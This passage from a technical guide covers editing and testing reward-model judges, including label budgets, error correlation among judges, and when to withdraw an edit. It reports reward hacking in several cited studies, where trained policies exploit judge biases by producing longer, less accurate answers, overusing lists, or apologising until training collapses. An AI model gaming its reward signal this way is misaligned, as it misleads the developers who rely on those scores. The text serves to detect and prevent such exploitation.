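People should then compare the optimised outputs without knowing which judge was used to produce them. They should assess each answer as a whole instead of applying the judge's criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a policy trained to satisfy a list of criteria for medical answers. When a panel of three strong models applied the criteria, it preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the criteria, they preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

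### A budget of 300 labels

Suppose a developer can collect 300 human labels. They could use 100 to fit the direction, 50 to choose the strength, 75 to test on fixed pairs and 75 to test on optimised outputs.

With 50 labels, a developer can only rule out a badly chosen strength. If two strengths give different verdicts on eight of the 50 pairs, chance alone typically produces an accuracy gap of about six percentage points. The developer should therefore try only a few strengths and choose the weakest one that does about as well as the best.

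The 75 labels for fixed pairs can detect a smaller improvement if they are used on pairs where the two judges disagree. Suppose the edit changes 16% of verdicts. A random sample of 75 pairs would contain about 12 changed verdicts, and the edit would have to correct at least 10 of them to reach p < 0.05. If the developer instead runs both judges on about 470 unlabelled pairs, the judges will disagree on about 75. The edit can then reach p < 0.05 by correcting 47 verdicts and breaking 28, a gain of only four points over all 470 pairs. Labelling only disagreements cannot reveal errors that both judges make.

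Half of the test labels go to optimised outputs because optimisation makes some flaws common enough to see. Suppose 1% of ordinary responses have a flaw that the judge scores above everything else. Then 75 best-of-64 choices will contain about 36 examples of it, while 75 ordinary responses will contain none almost half the time.

For each of the last 75 labels, a person compares an answer from the policy trained against the edited judge with one from the policy trained against the unedited judge, and notes any serious flaw. The table shows how often this test would miss a real problem. The test misses a general decline in quality if the result does not reach p < 0.05, and it misses a serious flaw if the sample contains no example of it.

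| Real problem with the edited judge's policy | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|
| Worse answer on 55% of prompts | 89% |
| Worse answer on 60% of prompts | 64% |
| Worse answer on 65% of prompts | 29% |
| Serious flaw in 1% of outputs | 47% |
| Serious flaw in 2% of outputs | 22% |
| Serious flaw in 4% of outputs | 5% |

An even result doesn't prove the edit is safe either. If the edited judge's policy wins 37 of the 75 comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 61%. If the comparisons are split between two reference policies, each gets only 37 or 38, and the margin of error for each grows to 16 points. The developer should report the two results separately, since an edit that helps one policy and harms the other could look neutral on average.

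The 100 fitting labels are the easiest to cut. If a program or a language model can create pairs that differ only in the targeted feature, a dozen or so pairs may be enough to find the direction, and they need no human verdicts. Moving 75 labels from fitting to the optimised outputs would reduce the overall margin of error on those outputs from 11 points to 8, but would still leave a 22% chance of missing a flaw that appears in 1% of them.

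### Keeping the unedited judge

After a last-layer projection, computing the original score alongside the edited one takes almost no extra compute, because both come from the same activation. The difference between the two scores depends only on how much of the removed direction a response contains. If this difference changes steadily during training, the policy is moving along that direction. If the edit targets length but the original and edited judges disagree about two responses of equal length, the direction must also contain something other than length. People should look at such cases first.

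Agreement between the edited and unedited judges is weak evidence that a verdict is correct, because any flaw the edit left alone affects both scores. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion, using the same correction as for labelled pairs that are not independent. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Suppose an edit changes 4% of the verdicts of a judge that is 80% accurate, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The errors of the edited and unedited judges then have a correlation of 0.875, so the two judges are worth only about 1.07 independent votes.

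A second judge from another model family is more informative than one from the same family, though still far from independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the same formula, two judges are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges if they come from the same family and 1.5 if they come from different ones.

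The unedited judge is also unreliable for comparing the two policies. If it overvalues length and the edit leads to shorter, better answers, it may score those answers lower. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead scores the policy's outputs every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The stronger judge may also be biased. A bias that adds the same amount to every score cannot make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, but a bias that depends on the text could, so the developer still needs some human labels.

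Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments show what such a comparison can catch. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. The panel's scores levelled off while the training judge's kept rising, so the training judge's scores alone gave no sign that training should stop. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

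### When another method is better

An edit suits a narrow, known flaw that a few examples can isolate. Retraining is better if the judge cannot recognise quality in the first place, or if no direction separates the flaw from useful behaviour, as Fein and colleagues found for sycophancy on most of their reward models. Retraining also makes sense when the judge and policy come from different starting models, because an edit cannot change the model a judge started from. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own setup instead of reusing the finished model. A retrained judge needs the same tests under optimisation as an edited one, because retraining can also replace one bias with another.

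Using several judges can help when their errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one reward model picked the best of many responses, reward models built from the same language model rated the picks higher than the others did, so they had inherited some of the same errors.

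They then used groups of five reward models to choose summaries. The chosen summaries beat the original policy's 90% of the time when the five models had different pretraining and 87.3% when they shared it, compared with an average of 85.3% when a single reward model chose. An edited copy of a judge shares even more with the original than these models shared with one another, so averaging the two scores should help less. If the edit is a last-layer projection, averaging is equivalent to applying the same edit at half strength.

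Even the more varied groups of reward models failed when all their members had the same bias. In a chat task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against a group of five, about 50% of answers were. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Averaging reward models cannot remove the mistakes they share, although if each model is unbiased, the shortfall from the best achievable policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of models n grows.

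More judges may also be a poor use of money if the aim is only accurate verdicts. Kohli asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote on one dataset and better on two others. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' groups of judges improved selection, so the case for several judges is stronger when a policy could exploit one judge's mistakes.

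Human review is the best option when there are few decisions and a single mistake could do serious harm. It is also safer when the budget is too small to detect the failure that matters. If a flaw in 1% of outputs would be unacceptable, 75 clean labels are not enough to approve the judge for unsupervised use. A developer could still use the judge to decide which outputs people should read first.

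### When to withdraw or refit an edit

A test result applies only to the policies and prompts tested, so the developer should repeat the test after changing the policy's base model, the training prompts or the amount of optimisation. Between tests, a change in a tracked feature, or in how often the edited and unedited judges disagree, is a reason to collect new human labels. If people prefer the outputs obtained with the unedited judge, the developer should withdraw the edit.

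Policies can change a lot within one training run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally favoured apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. The paper proposes a reward model that adapts to the policy's changing internal states. For an edited judge, a simpler response is to pause training, fit a new direction on the policy's current outputs and test again. The new test needs new labels if the old ones were used to choose the new edit.

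If an edit fails during training, switching back to the original judge restores the bias the edit was meant to remove, and continuing to train would let the policy exploit that bias again. It is safer to return to the last version of the policy that passed human review and resume training only when a judge has passed the test.
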